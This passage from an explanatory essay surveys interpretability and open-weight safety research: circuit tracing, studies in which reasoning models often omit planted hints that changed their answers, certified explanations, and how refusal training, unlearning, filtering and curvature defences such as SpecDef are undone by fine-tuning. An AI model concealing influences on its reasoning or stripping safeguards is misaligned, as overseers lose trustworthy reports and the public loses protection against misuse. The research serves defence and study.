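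Suppressing features gives better evidence. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured in the real model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors built up over later layers. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a related weakness in small vision models. Circuits that other methods chose by testing sample inputs stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to those inputs.

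Holding attention fixed leaves a large gap in what the graph can explain. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 from three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the letter B in its answer to the B beside the correct option. It did not show how the model picked out 1945, because that step depended on attention. A safety inspector would also want to explain how a model responds to disguised dangerous requests, such as one for malicious code in scrambled spelling. In that case, error terms took up almost the whole graph for the prompt, and nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from.

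A trace also covers only one prompt. It can show how a model added 57 and 39 without showing its general method for addition. Lindsey and colleagues point out that other research found that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, whereas traces of the same task show lookup tables. Both descriptions may predict the right sums, but the tables may partly be an artifact of the transcoder.

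### A model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text as an explanation, but it is itself an output and may leave out something that affected the answer.

Researchers test this with planted hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

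*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models, using 498 questions, six types of hint and 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Young calls all 12 models open-weight but lists the size of Seed-1.6-Flash as undisclosed, which would be odd because anyone can measure a model whose weights they can download. Acknowledgment also varied with the type of hint. The models acknowledged professors' opinions and similar social pressure 53.9% of the time, but hints that relied on consistency only 35.5% of the time. Training method and model family predicted the results better than size did.

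These percentages depend on how the text is classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about social pressure, some of the classifiers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance.

A model's reasoning also reveals more than its final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the hints' influence. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. Mismatches between reasoning and answer also varied widely by model, occurring in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

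An acknowledged hint is weak evidence that the rest of the reasoning is complete, because the test covers only influences the researchers planted. A model that reliably mentions one kind of influence may not mention another. Young also cites work on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Incomplete reasoning can still help catch bad behaviour, as other researchers argue, but Anna's doctor should not treat it as a full account of why Heron chose a drug.

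Young ran these tests through an API, so they did not require the weights. A person who runs the model can test more, because no host can hide or summarise its reasoning. They can cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. But they can also fine-tune a copy to write more reassuring reasoning.

### What outsiders have found, and what it costs them

Open weights have let separate teams check each other's explanations of the same model. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues published an account of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the same task with cross-layer transcoders and also found parts of the model that promote larger numbers. But the details differed. Many of Goodfire's features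 applied only to a narrow range of starting years, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for the task. Goodfire considers the result a validation of circuit tracing, but also a hint that such tools may break a calculation down in their own way. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done either study if GPT-2's weights had been kept private.

Circuit tracing began on closed models, where outsiders could not check it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for tracing popular open-weight models, and several groups then reproduced many of the original findings on small models. These reproductions support the method more than they support any particular claim about Claude. People have since made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, which they can use with only a web browser. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used openly released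 transcoders to study whether Qwen 3 models plan ahead.

Critics object that people without skill, computing power or training data can learn little from access to the weights. Explaining a model does take substantial resources. To make Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, at least 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has. Even after pruning, a graph often contains hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and an expert needs considerable time to interpret it. A clinic is unlikely to do this for one prescription. But once someone has trained and published a dictionary, others can use it instead of training their own, and a patient can benefit from an expert's findings without repeating the analysis.

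Sharing tools does not make up for missing training data. Suppose researchers found a feature in Heron that lowers the recommended dose for women. They could measure its effect and suppress it, but they could not determine from the weights whether it came from sound medical evidence, old prejudice in the patients' letters or an error in the records. They would need to examine the training data, which Heron's developer could not publish without exposing the patients.

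## Can an explanation be certified as correct?

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. Researchers broadly accept differential privacy as the formal definition of privacy, but they have several definitions of an explanation, which can give different accounts of the same answer.

A toy triage model receives three facts about a patient, each 1 if true and 0 if false: chest pain (*a*), age over 65 (*b*) and smoking (*c*). It answers "urgent" when 2*a* + *b* + *c* is at least 2. For a patient with all three, the total is 4. If a researcher sets one fact at a time to 0, the answer never changes, so by that test no fact matters. Yet chest pain alone is enough to guarantee the answer, and so are age and smoking together. To change the answer, chest pain and one of the other two would have to be false. These accounts are all correct, but they answer different questions, so anyone who wants a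 certified explanation has to choose a question first.

Some properties of an explanation can be proved. An explanation is sufficient if the facts it includes guarantee the answer, minimal if it includes no more facts than necessary, and stable if small changes to the input leave it much the same. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) use "computational interpretability" to mean how efficiently an algorithm can produce explanations of a model, and distinguish this from human understanding.

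No proof can show that a doctor understands an explanation. A researcher could test this by asking doctors who have seen the explanation to predict the model's answers for new patients, then comparing their predictions with those of doctors who had no explanation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites experiments in which people predicted a model's behaviour better from conditions like "chest pain is enough" than from importance scores. Such measurements may not carry over to other people or tasks.

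### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that fixes the model's output whatever values the other inputs take. If *f* is the model, *x* the actual input and *S* the set, then *S* is a sufficient reason when

*f*(values from *x* inside *S*, values from *z* outside *S*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible *z*.

Suppose the triage model classifies a patient who has chest pain, is over 65 and does not smoke, so (*a*, *b*, *c*) = (1, 1, 0). Chest pain alone is a sufficient reason for "urgent", because the total would be 2 even if *b* and *c* were both 0. Age and non-smoking together are not sufficient, because without chest pain the total would be 1.

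Suppose a clinic fine-tunes the model, which changes the 2 to 1.9. The patient still gets the answer "urgent", with a total of 2.9, and the new model gives the same answer as the old one on seven of the eight possible inputs. But chest pain alone no longer guarantees the answer "urgent", because the total is only 1.9 when *b* and *c* are 0. The explanation now has to include both *a* and *b*.

The certificate therefore applies only to one exact model file. Testing the model's answers on this patient would not have revealed that the old explanation had become false. A longer explanation can remain correct after larger changes to the weights. "Chest pain and age over 65" was also sufficient in the original model, and it would stay sufficient until the weight on chest pain fell below 1. Someone could use such a margin to certify an explanation for a stated range of weights, but fine-tuning a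 language model can change billions of weights at once.

An explanation's certificate may fail after a small change to the model's weights, but anyone with the weights can check it, and can run the check again on a modified copy, as far as their computing power allows. A differential privacy guarantee still holds after every later change to the weights, but outsiders cannot confirm it from the weights file.

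### How a verifier finds one

Nobody can try every *z* when the inputs are continuous, so researchers use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input within a stated range leads to a stated output. Many verifiers calculate a range for each unit of the network instead of a single value, and use the ranges from one layer to calculate those in the next.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example. A network receives the input (0, 1, 1), scores one class 15 and another 46, and picks the second. To test whether the last two inputs are a sufficient reason for that choice, the verifier keeps them at 1 and lets the first vary from 0 to 1. A hidden unit with weights 2, 2 and 1 then ranges from 3 to 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives 15 to 22 for the first class and 46 to 55 for the second. These ranges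 do not overlap, so the network's choice cannot change.

If the output ranges overlap, the answer might still be safe, because ranges calculated this way are often too wide. The method ignores connections between units. For *x* − *x*, with *x* between 0 and 1, it gives a range from −1 to 1, though the true value is always 0. A verifier can split the problem into smaller cases and calculate tighter ranges for each.

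To find a short explanation, the program starts with every input fixed and frees them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the answer still cannot change, the input stays free. Otherwise the program fixes it again. This takes one check per input and ends with a set from which nothing can be dropped. The set may not be the smallest, because it depends on the order in which the inputs are freed. For the triage patient with all three risk factors, freeing chest pain first gives the explanation "age and smoking", while freeing age first gives "chest pain".

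Bassan and colleagues speed up this search by merging similar units into one unit with a range wide enough to cover them all. Any explanation that the verifier proves sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. In the small example, keeping only the third input fixed gave overlapping ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59 after merging. Splitting one merged unit narrowed them to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, so the proof succeeded.

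The method was tested on three image classifiers and compared with Anchors, a popular method that tests samples and does not provide proofs. The weight counts in the table are totals calculated from the published layer sizes.

| Images | Weights in the network | Average time per certified explanation | Anchors explanations that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.4 million | 2 minutes | 25% |
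| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4.2 million | 20 minutes | 3% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.6 million | 2 hours 51 minutes | 17% |

Every certified explanation was sufficient by construction, but only if the pixels outside it varied by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for the photographs. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, most people would not notice such a change. So the proof does not mean that the chosen pixels determine the answer regardless of the rest of the picture.

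The size of a certified explanation also depends heavily on how much the other inputs are allowed to vary. For the same network giving the same answers on handwritten digits, the average certified explanation contained 59 of the 784 pixels when the others could vary by 0.007, and 219 when they could vary by 0.012.

### Why the problem is hard

Even checking one proposed explanation can be very slow. If the input range allows each of *k* ReLU units to be either zero or positive, a verifier may have to rule out up to 2*ᵏ* combinations, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 units. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Verifiers are still useful because many cases are easier than the worst case.

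Finding the smallest sufficient reason also requires searching over sets of inputs, and *n* inputs have 2*ⁿ* sets. The problem is NP-hard even for a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow by hand. For neural networks, it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still.

Researchers have tried to make the task easier by requiring a high probability instead of certainty. In the fine-tuned triage model, suppose *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1 with equal chance. Chest pain then leads to "urgent" 75% of the time. But adding the fact that the patient does not smoke lowers the figure to 50%, so a longer explanation can be worse than a shorter one. As a result, a program that frees inputs one at a time is no longer guaranteed to find a minimal set.

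Bassan and colleagues prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this difficulty disappears when an explanation covers the model's behaviour across all inputs rather than for one patient. For each input, they take the probability that another input with the same values in *S* gets the same answer, then average it over all inputs. In the fine-tuned triage model, this average is 62.5% when *S* contains only chest pain and 75% when it also contains smoking. Adding a feature to *S* never lowers the average, so a simple search finds a minimal set.

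This search takes polynomial time if the probabilities come from a fixed list of records and the model itself runs in polynomial time. The same task for a single prediction remains NP-hard for neural networks. The general version needs only the model's outputs on those records, so in principle it could work for a large language model.

However, the guarantee covers only those records, so an explanation can be proven correct without showing how the model works. Suppose each record includes a patient number among the inputs. No two patients share a number, so no other record can match Anna's and get a different answer. The patient number alone would therefore count as a perfect explanation of the whole model, even if the model ignored it.

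### Certified circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. To test one, they switch off the rest of the network or set it to typical values, then check whether the circuit still gives nearly the same output as the full network. Hadad and colleagues showed how fragile circuits chosen from samples can be, and also developed a way to certify circuits.

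The verifier receives the full model and the circuit, both with the same input, and tries to prove that their outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a small neighbourhood. A second kind of certificate covers the values that researchers substitute for the parts missing from the circuit. The verifier checks every set of values that those parts could take for inputs in a given range, rather than only zeros or averages.

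The next table compares certified circuits with circuits chosen by testing samples. "Parts" are single units in the digit task and image filters in the other tasks. Each circuit had to work for three images and their neighbourhoods.

| Task | Parts in the network | Average parts in sampled circuit | Average parts in certified circuit | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Average time to certify |
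|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Position of an aircraft on a runway | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger, so the sampled ones had mostly failed because they lacked a few parts. Finding a sampled circuit took less than a second. Certifying circuits against substituted values took longer, with the average reaching 90 minutes for the photographs.

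The certificates become less useful as the neighbourhood they cover widens. When Hadad and colleagues made it five times as wide for the digits, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the network's 31 units, too close to the whole network to explain much. In the main image tests, the proof also covered only the score of the correct class, and allowed the circuit's score to differ from the network's by up to 2 points, or 5 for the traffic signs. It therefore did not ensure that the two would choose the same class.

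Hadad and colleagues also prove conditions under which a circuit is minimal. Removing parts one at a time can miss parts that cancel out. For example, a network that calculates ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + *x* outputs just *x*. Removing either ReLU term alone changes the result, so a program that tests single removals keeps both, although removing the pair would change nothing. This cannot happen if the certificate covers both changed inputs and substituted values, the range for the substituted values includes the input range, and any mixture of values from that range is also allowed. The resulting circuit then contains no smaller circuit that would also work, though a smaller one might exist elsewhere in the network.

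Even with a perfect certificate, a person still has to label the parts, as with dictionary features.

### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in these experiments has about 4.2 million weights, and the network that classifies digits in the circuit experiments has 10,479. VaultGemma has roughly 240 times as many weights as the largest network, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale has about 160,000 times as many. Both research teams acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, but the teams expect rapid progress.

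Size is only part of the problem, since the traffic-sign classifier takes far longer than a photograph classifier with seven times as many weights. Exact verification works for networks made of straight-line pieces, such as ReLU units. Language models also use attention, which multiplies activations together, so a verifier has to use approximate ranges that can widen from layer to layer. A search that frees one token at a time would need to check the whole model 500 times for a 500-token letter.

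It is also unclear what a sufficient reason should mean for text. Suppose the words "severe penicillin allergy" are claimed to be a sufficient reason for Heron to avoid penicillin. Under the strict definition, Heron's answer must stay the same whatever else is in Anna's letter, even a sentence stating that the allergy record belongs to another patient. A good model should change its answer in that case, so the strict explanation might have to include nearly the whole letter. Allowing only small changes works for brightness, but adding "no" or "not" to a letter can reverse its meaning. Someone would have to specify which rewritten letters count, and the proof would cover only those.

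### What attribution scores cannot show

Most people who want an explanation use attribution scores instead, because they take far less computation. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and three colleagues published an impossibility theorem about attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over some reference inputs. A method is linear if, whenever a model is the sum of two simpler models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the best-known methods, have both properties.

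The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is fairly rich, meaning that a model's behaviour near one input can change without changing its output at that input or its average output. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution scores may do no better than guessing at how the model's output changes when an input changes. Suppose a risk model has one input, *x*, spread evenly between 0 and 1. One version returns *x* and another returns 1 − *x*. For a patient with *x* = 0.5, both return 0.5, which is also their average output, so completeness requires an attribution score of zero in both versions. But a small increase in *x* raises the risk in one version and lowers it in the other. Any rule that predicts the direction of change from the score alone gives the same answer for both versions, so it must be wrong about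 one of them.

The theorem extends this argument to models with many inputs and to common uses of attribution, such as checking whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore, or finding what a person could change to get a better result. For instance, a rejected borrower might learn from the scores that income counted against them, but not whether a slightly higher income would help.

This is a worst-case result. It does not show that SHAP misleads people about most models that developers train, and extra knowledge about a model can make SHAP's scores informative. The theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear, which excludes plain gradients. It does not address whether people understand a given explanation, and it does not rule out sufficient reasons or certified circuits.

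It also doesn't rule out testing the model directly. In the example, one more run at *x* = 0.6 would show which version the doctor has. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on suitably changed inputs, which is easy with open weights.

### Models built to be interpretable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has long argued that for high-stakes decisions people should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The best evidence that this helps with proofs comes from additive models. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results:

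*f*(*x*) = β + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Each small network has one input, so a person can plot it as a curve and see how, say, age affects the score.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to find the smallest sufficient reason. Suppose a loan applicant scores 3, and the bank refuses anyone below 0. The verifier examines each curve separately and finds that changes to the four inputs could lower the score by at most 2.5, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Together, these changes could lower it by 5.2, enough to reverse the decision. If the first input stays fixed, the others can lower the score by only 2.7, so that input is a sufficient reason by itself. When a model has many inputs, the program sorts them by their largest possible effect and searches the list by repeatedly halving it. A thousand inputs would need only about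 ten checks of the whole model.

On three datasets, one medical and two about credit, the average explanation had 3.8 to 5.6 inputs and took 36 seconds to just over 5 minutes to find. On one credit dataset, the older one-at-a-time search was faster, but its explanations were about 1.7 to 2.8 times as long.

Reading the curves without a proof was unreliable even for these simple models. When the researchers checked 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve instead of using the verifier, only 31% of the explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on the other were sufficient, because the samples missed narrow peaks and dips.

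Bassan and colleagues say additive models have been competitive in accuracy on tabular data, and researchers have applied these models in healthcare. But additive models cannot represent some simple rules. Suppose a model should warn a doctor when a patient takes neither or both of two blood thinners. In an additive model, the scores for "neither" and "both" always add up to the same total as the scores for "only the first" and "only the second", so the first two scores cannot both be above the warning level while the other two are below it.

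The meaning of free text depends on such interactions throughout. In an additive model of Anna's letter, the word "allergy" would contribute the same amount after "no known" as after "severe". A developer could add a term for every pair of tokens, but a 500-token letter has almost 125,000 pairs, and many meanings depend on more than two words.

Combining simple models can also make their explanations harder to check. Bassan and colleagues studied ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, and proved that checking a sufficient reason is easy for one linear model but intractable in general for an ensemble of two. With decision trees, checking remains manageable for a small ensemble but not for a large one, even when each tree is tiny. A hospital that adds a second simple model to improve accuracy may therefore lose the ability to certify its explanations.

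Self-explaining models cover a wider range of tasks. In 2025, Shahaf Bassan, Ron Eliav and Shlomit Gur trained image and text classifiers to output a sufficient reason with every answer, and reported accuracy comparable to that of ordinary models. Training favours reasons that hold for the replacement inputs it tries, but does not prove that they hold for all others, so a verifier would still have to check each reason.

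In an open-weight model with an additive design, the inputs contribute separately whatever the weights are, so fine-tuning cannot change that unless somebody also changes the design. A certificate for a single answer lacks this advantage. Fine-tuning may change the curves and invalidate old explanations, but a clinic can certify new ones within minutes. An additive design would not make Heron itself explainable, because Heron reads letters. A hospital could use Heron to extract facts from Anna's letter and a small additive model to choose the dose from them. It could then prove which facts determined the dose, but not that Heron had extracted them correctly.

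## Do safeguards survive when anyone can change the weights?

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Suppose Heron's developer wants every copy to be useless to someone making a nerve agent. It can train the model to refuse, try to remove the knowledge after training, or keep the knowledge out of the training data. All three make misuse harder, and the last has held up best in tests. But no developer can prove a useful lower bound on the effort needed to undo any of them, and recent theory partly explains why.

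### Refusal, unlearning and filtering

To train a model to refuse, a developer fine-tunes it on dangerous requests paired with refusals. This makes the model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal, but most of what it learned about chemistry or biology stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, argues that suppressing knowledge this way is plausible only while users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors. Casper and colleagues note that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable safeguards.

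Unlearning tries to remove a model's knowledge of a chosen topic. The developer trains the finished model further so that it does badly on that topic and as well as before on everything else. Much of the knowledge seems to survive, because a little more training brings it back. Casper and colleagues report that testers have consistently undone both unlearning and safety fine-tuning within dozens of steps (updates of the weights).

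In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates attacks on the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on harmful text, and adjusts the weights so that such attacks have less effect. The teams that invent these methods often report that the safeguards withstand training on thousands of harmful examples or more. When other teams attack them, even the best safeguards last only several hundred training steps. One likely reason is that each method prepares the model for a narrow range of attacks. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

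In filtering, the developer removes documents about the topic from the training data before pretraining, so the model has little chance to learn it.

Safeguards can also disappear by accident. When a clinic fine-tunes Heron on its appointment records, training rewards the model only for predicting those records, and nothing preserves its refusals. Compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards.

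### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the study behind EleutherAI's post, tested how well filtering holds up. They chose biology topics that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. To measure that knowledge they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Their filtering pipeline has two stages:

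1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. A program then searches the training data and keeps every document that contains fewer than two of these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this stage.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checks the rest. It removes documents that score above a threshold and puts the others back.

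The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document the key terms catch, including many harmless ones. A milder version uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension. The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of the biothreat test that does not show the model the answer options.

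The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the unwanted topics, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the safeguards the team had added after pretraining. Their biothreat scores also did not change when the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, which can damage safeguards by accident. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the activations harmful text produces.

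O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They suggest that good training text may be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. However, they do not know how much effort an attacker would need to make an effective dataset.

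Filtering fails when the dangerous information is in the prompt. The team prepared 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A capable model can use a document that was not in its training data, just as Heron can discuss a new patient's letter. Circuit breaking blocked these answers, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection. But every defence failed when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

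It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, note that human experts search the web better than novices do. A model that knows the field might likewise find and use documents better than one that doesn't, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

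Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were not consistently harder to corrupt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a small share of documents. Filtering can fail even for technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

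### Training a model away from a topic

Developers can also use the documents they filter out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters on data with medical text removed, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they added one step that made some of the removed text less probable. After pretraining, they measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the results for the largest models.

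| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then a common unlearning method | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

Suppression's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, starting at about 3 times in the smallest models. This is encouraging, because many defences have been tested only on small models and may not carry over to larger ones. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the largest model. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Suppression also did some damage to the models' knowledge of biology, which would be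 a serious problem if the suppressed subject were close to one that users need.

### Why missing information does not prove resistance

All these figures come from attacks tried so far. A better attack might need fewer steps, so tests can lower the estimate of the effort an attacker needs but cannot prove a minimum.

A proven minimum would be a certificate of tamper resistance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it as a lower bound on the number of updates an attacker needs. For released weights *w* and a stated family of attacks, it has the form

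*B*(*s*(*w*)) ≤ τ(*w*, *A*) for every attack *A* in the family.

Here τ is the number of updates before the model's error on the harmful task falls to a chosen level. The developer can state *s*(*w*) for the model at release, and *B* converts it into a number of updates. If *B* is 500, no attack in the family can succeed in fewer than 500 updates.

The idea behind filtering suggests defining *s* as the amount of information about the harmful data that remains in the model. If none remains, an attacker would seem to have to teach the model everything. The usual measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the data. But a bound based only on mutual information must hold for every model with the same amount of it, including the one that is easiest to retrain.

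The paper illustrates the problem with a model that has a single parameter, θ, and always outputs θ. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the model trains on 100 examples. One is harmful, with a label *Y* that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the other 99 are safe, with the label 0. Each update moves θ a tenth of the way towards the current label. If the harmful example comes last, θ ends at 0.1 or −0.1. If it comes first, the safe examples shrink its effect, and θ ends at about 0.000003 or −0.000003.

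Whether the harmful example came first or last in the original training, the sign of θ reveals *Y*, so the two models contain exactly the same information. Suppose an attacker then fine-tunes each model on the harmful example, moving θ 1% of the way towards *Y* at each step. Getting within 0.1 of *Y* takes 219 steps if the harmful example came last and 230 if it came first. The gap is small, but it proves that the amount of information does not determine how long recovery takes.

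Another example from the paper rules out any useful certificate of this kind. A model multiplies its input, which is always +1 or −1, by a number *a*. The harmful task is to output the input unchanged. The developer never trains the model on this task and releases it with *a* = 0, so it always outputs 0. Its weights hold no information about the harmful data, and its outputs give no information about the right answers. But a single update of the right size sets *a* to 1, after which the model does the task perfectly. A certificate based on zero information has to cover this model, so it cannot guarantee that an attacker needs more than one update.

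Something similar could happen with a filtered language model, because harmless biology may teach it most of what it needs to learn a dangerous topic quickly. In one of the paper's experiments, a tiny pretrained language model with no earlier training on the task learned to recognise certain kinds of news story in about 75 updates. The same network starting from random weights had not learned the task after 1,000 updates.

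Rosati and colleagues prove that a safety certificate cannot rest only on information being missing from the model. A valid certificate would also need assumptions that limit how quickly the model can learn during an attack. Filtering or unlearning may still slow many attacks, and Rosati and colleagues do not claim that either is useless.

### The challenge to Deep Ignorance

The same paper questions whether filtering explains the Deep Ignorance results. Rewriting a model's weights can make it learn faster or slower in later training without changing its current outputs. The researchers did this to one filtered and one unfiltered model from the Deep Ignorance study. They then trained each version for 293 updates on WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on 100 held-out questions. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

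| Model | Form of the weights | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | As released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. The rewriting also made the unfiltered model look resistant to tampering, although nobody had removed anything from its training data. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once testers account for the form of the weights.

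That conclusion goes further than the evidence. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one. Because the test used only 100 questions and three runs, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to more than 12 points. The experiment also covered only one model family, with one learning rate and far fewer updates than the original 10,000.

This attack also trained the model on multiple-choice questions like those in the final exam, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text. Training on such questions can teach a model to exploit the format without learning much biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark, about the same as the filtered model scored as released. To reduce this problem, O'Brien and colleagues used versions of the test with many of the easily guessed questions removed. They do not seem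 to have published a reply to the challenge.

Other evidence also suggests that the original figure overstates the protection. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked ten existing defences at several learning rates. At the most effective rate, the filtered Deep Ignorance model reached 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 updates. The other nine defences, all applied to a different model, lasted between 20 and 66 updates, compared with about 10 for that model undefended. The figures of 126 and 10,000 are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different settings and measures of success. Filtering still did best of the ten, but its lead was much smaller than in the original study.

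### The limits of slowing an attacker down

The February paper also examines defences that slow further training. If the model's error has high curvature around the current weights, the learning rate has to be very small, or the updates overshoot and wreck the model. A defender can therefore try to increase this curvature before release.

Rosati and colleagues built such a defence, called SpecDef. It enlarges some of the numbers in the weights and compensates elsewhere, so the model's outputs stay the same. Benchmark scores changed by no more than about a point. When the defence was set strong enough, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the language models at every learning rate the team tried, and optimisers designed to cope with high curvature did not overcome it.

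However, the team also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. Let *M* be the largest factor by which any layer of the network can stretch its input. In a network with *n* layers, the attacker can reduce *M* to *M*^(1/*k*) by adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers, without changing what the model does. If *M* is a million, *k* = 3 brings it down to 100 and makes the network about three times as deep. If the defender then squares *M*, the attacker only has to double *k*. In a test on a small language model, undoing the defence took 4 to 10 times as many parameters and raised the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

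The proof assumes that inputs have a limited size and that the operations between the layers of weights cannot greatly amplify signals or add sharp curvature. Under these assumptions, only changes to the weights can increase the curvature without limit, so the attack works against every defence that relies on increasing the curvature. The paper extends the result to common network designs under further technical conditions. The result does not rule out defences that work in another way, and it does not cover attackers who have the resources to train a new model from scratch or to train another model to copy the released one.

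SpecDef may still be useful against accidents, because careless fine-tuning would be unlikely to remove the safeguards. But it also blocks harmless training, so a clinic could not adapt Heron to its own records. The paper suggests that later versions might block only certain kinds of training.

### What a developer can claim

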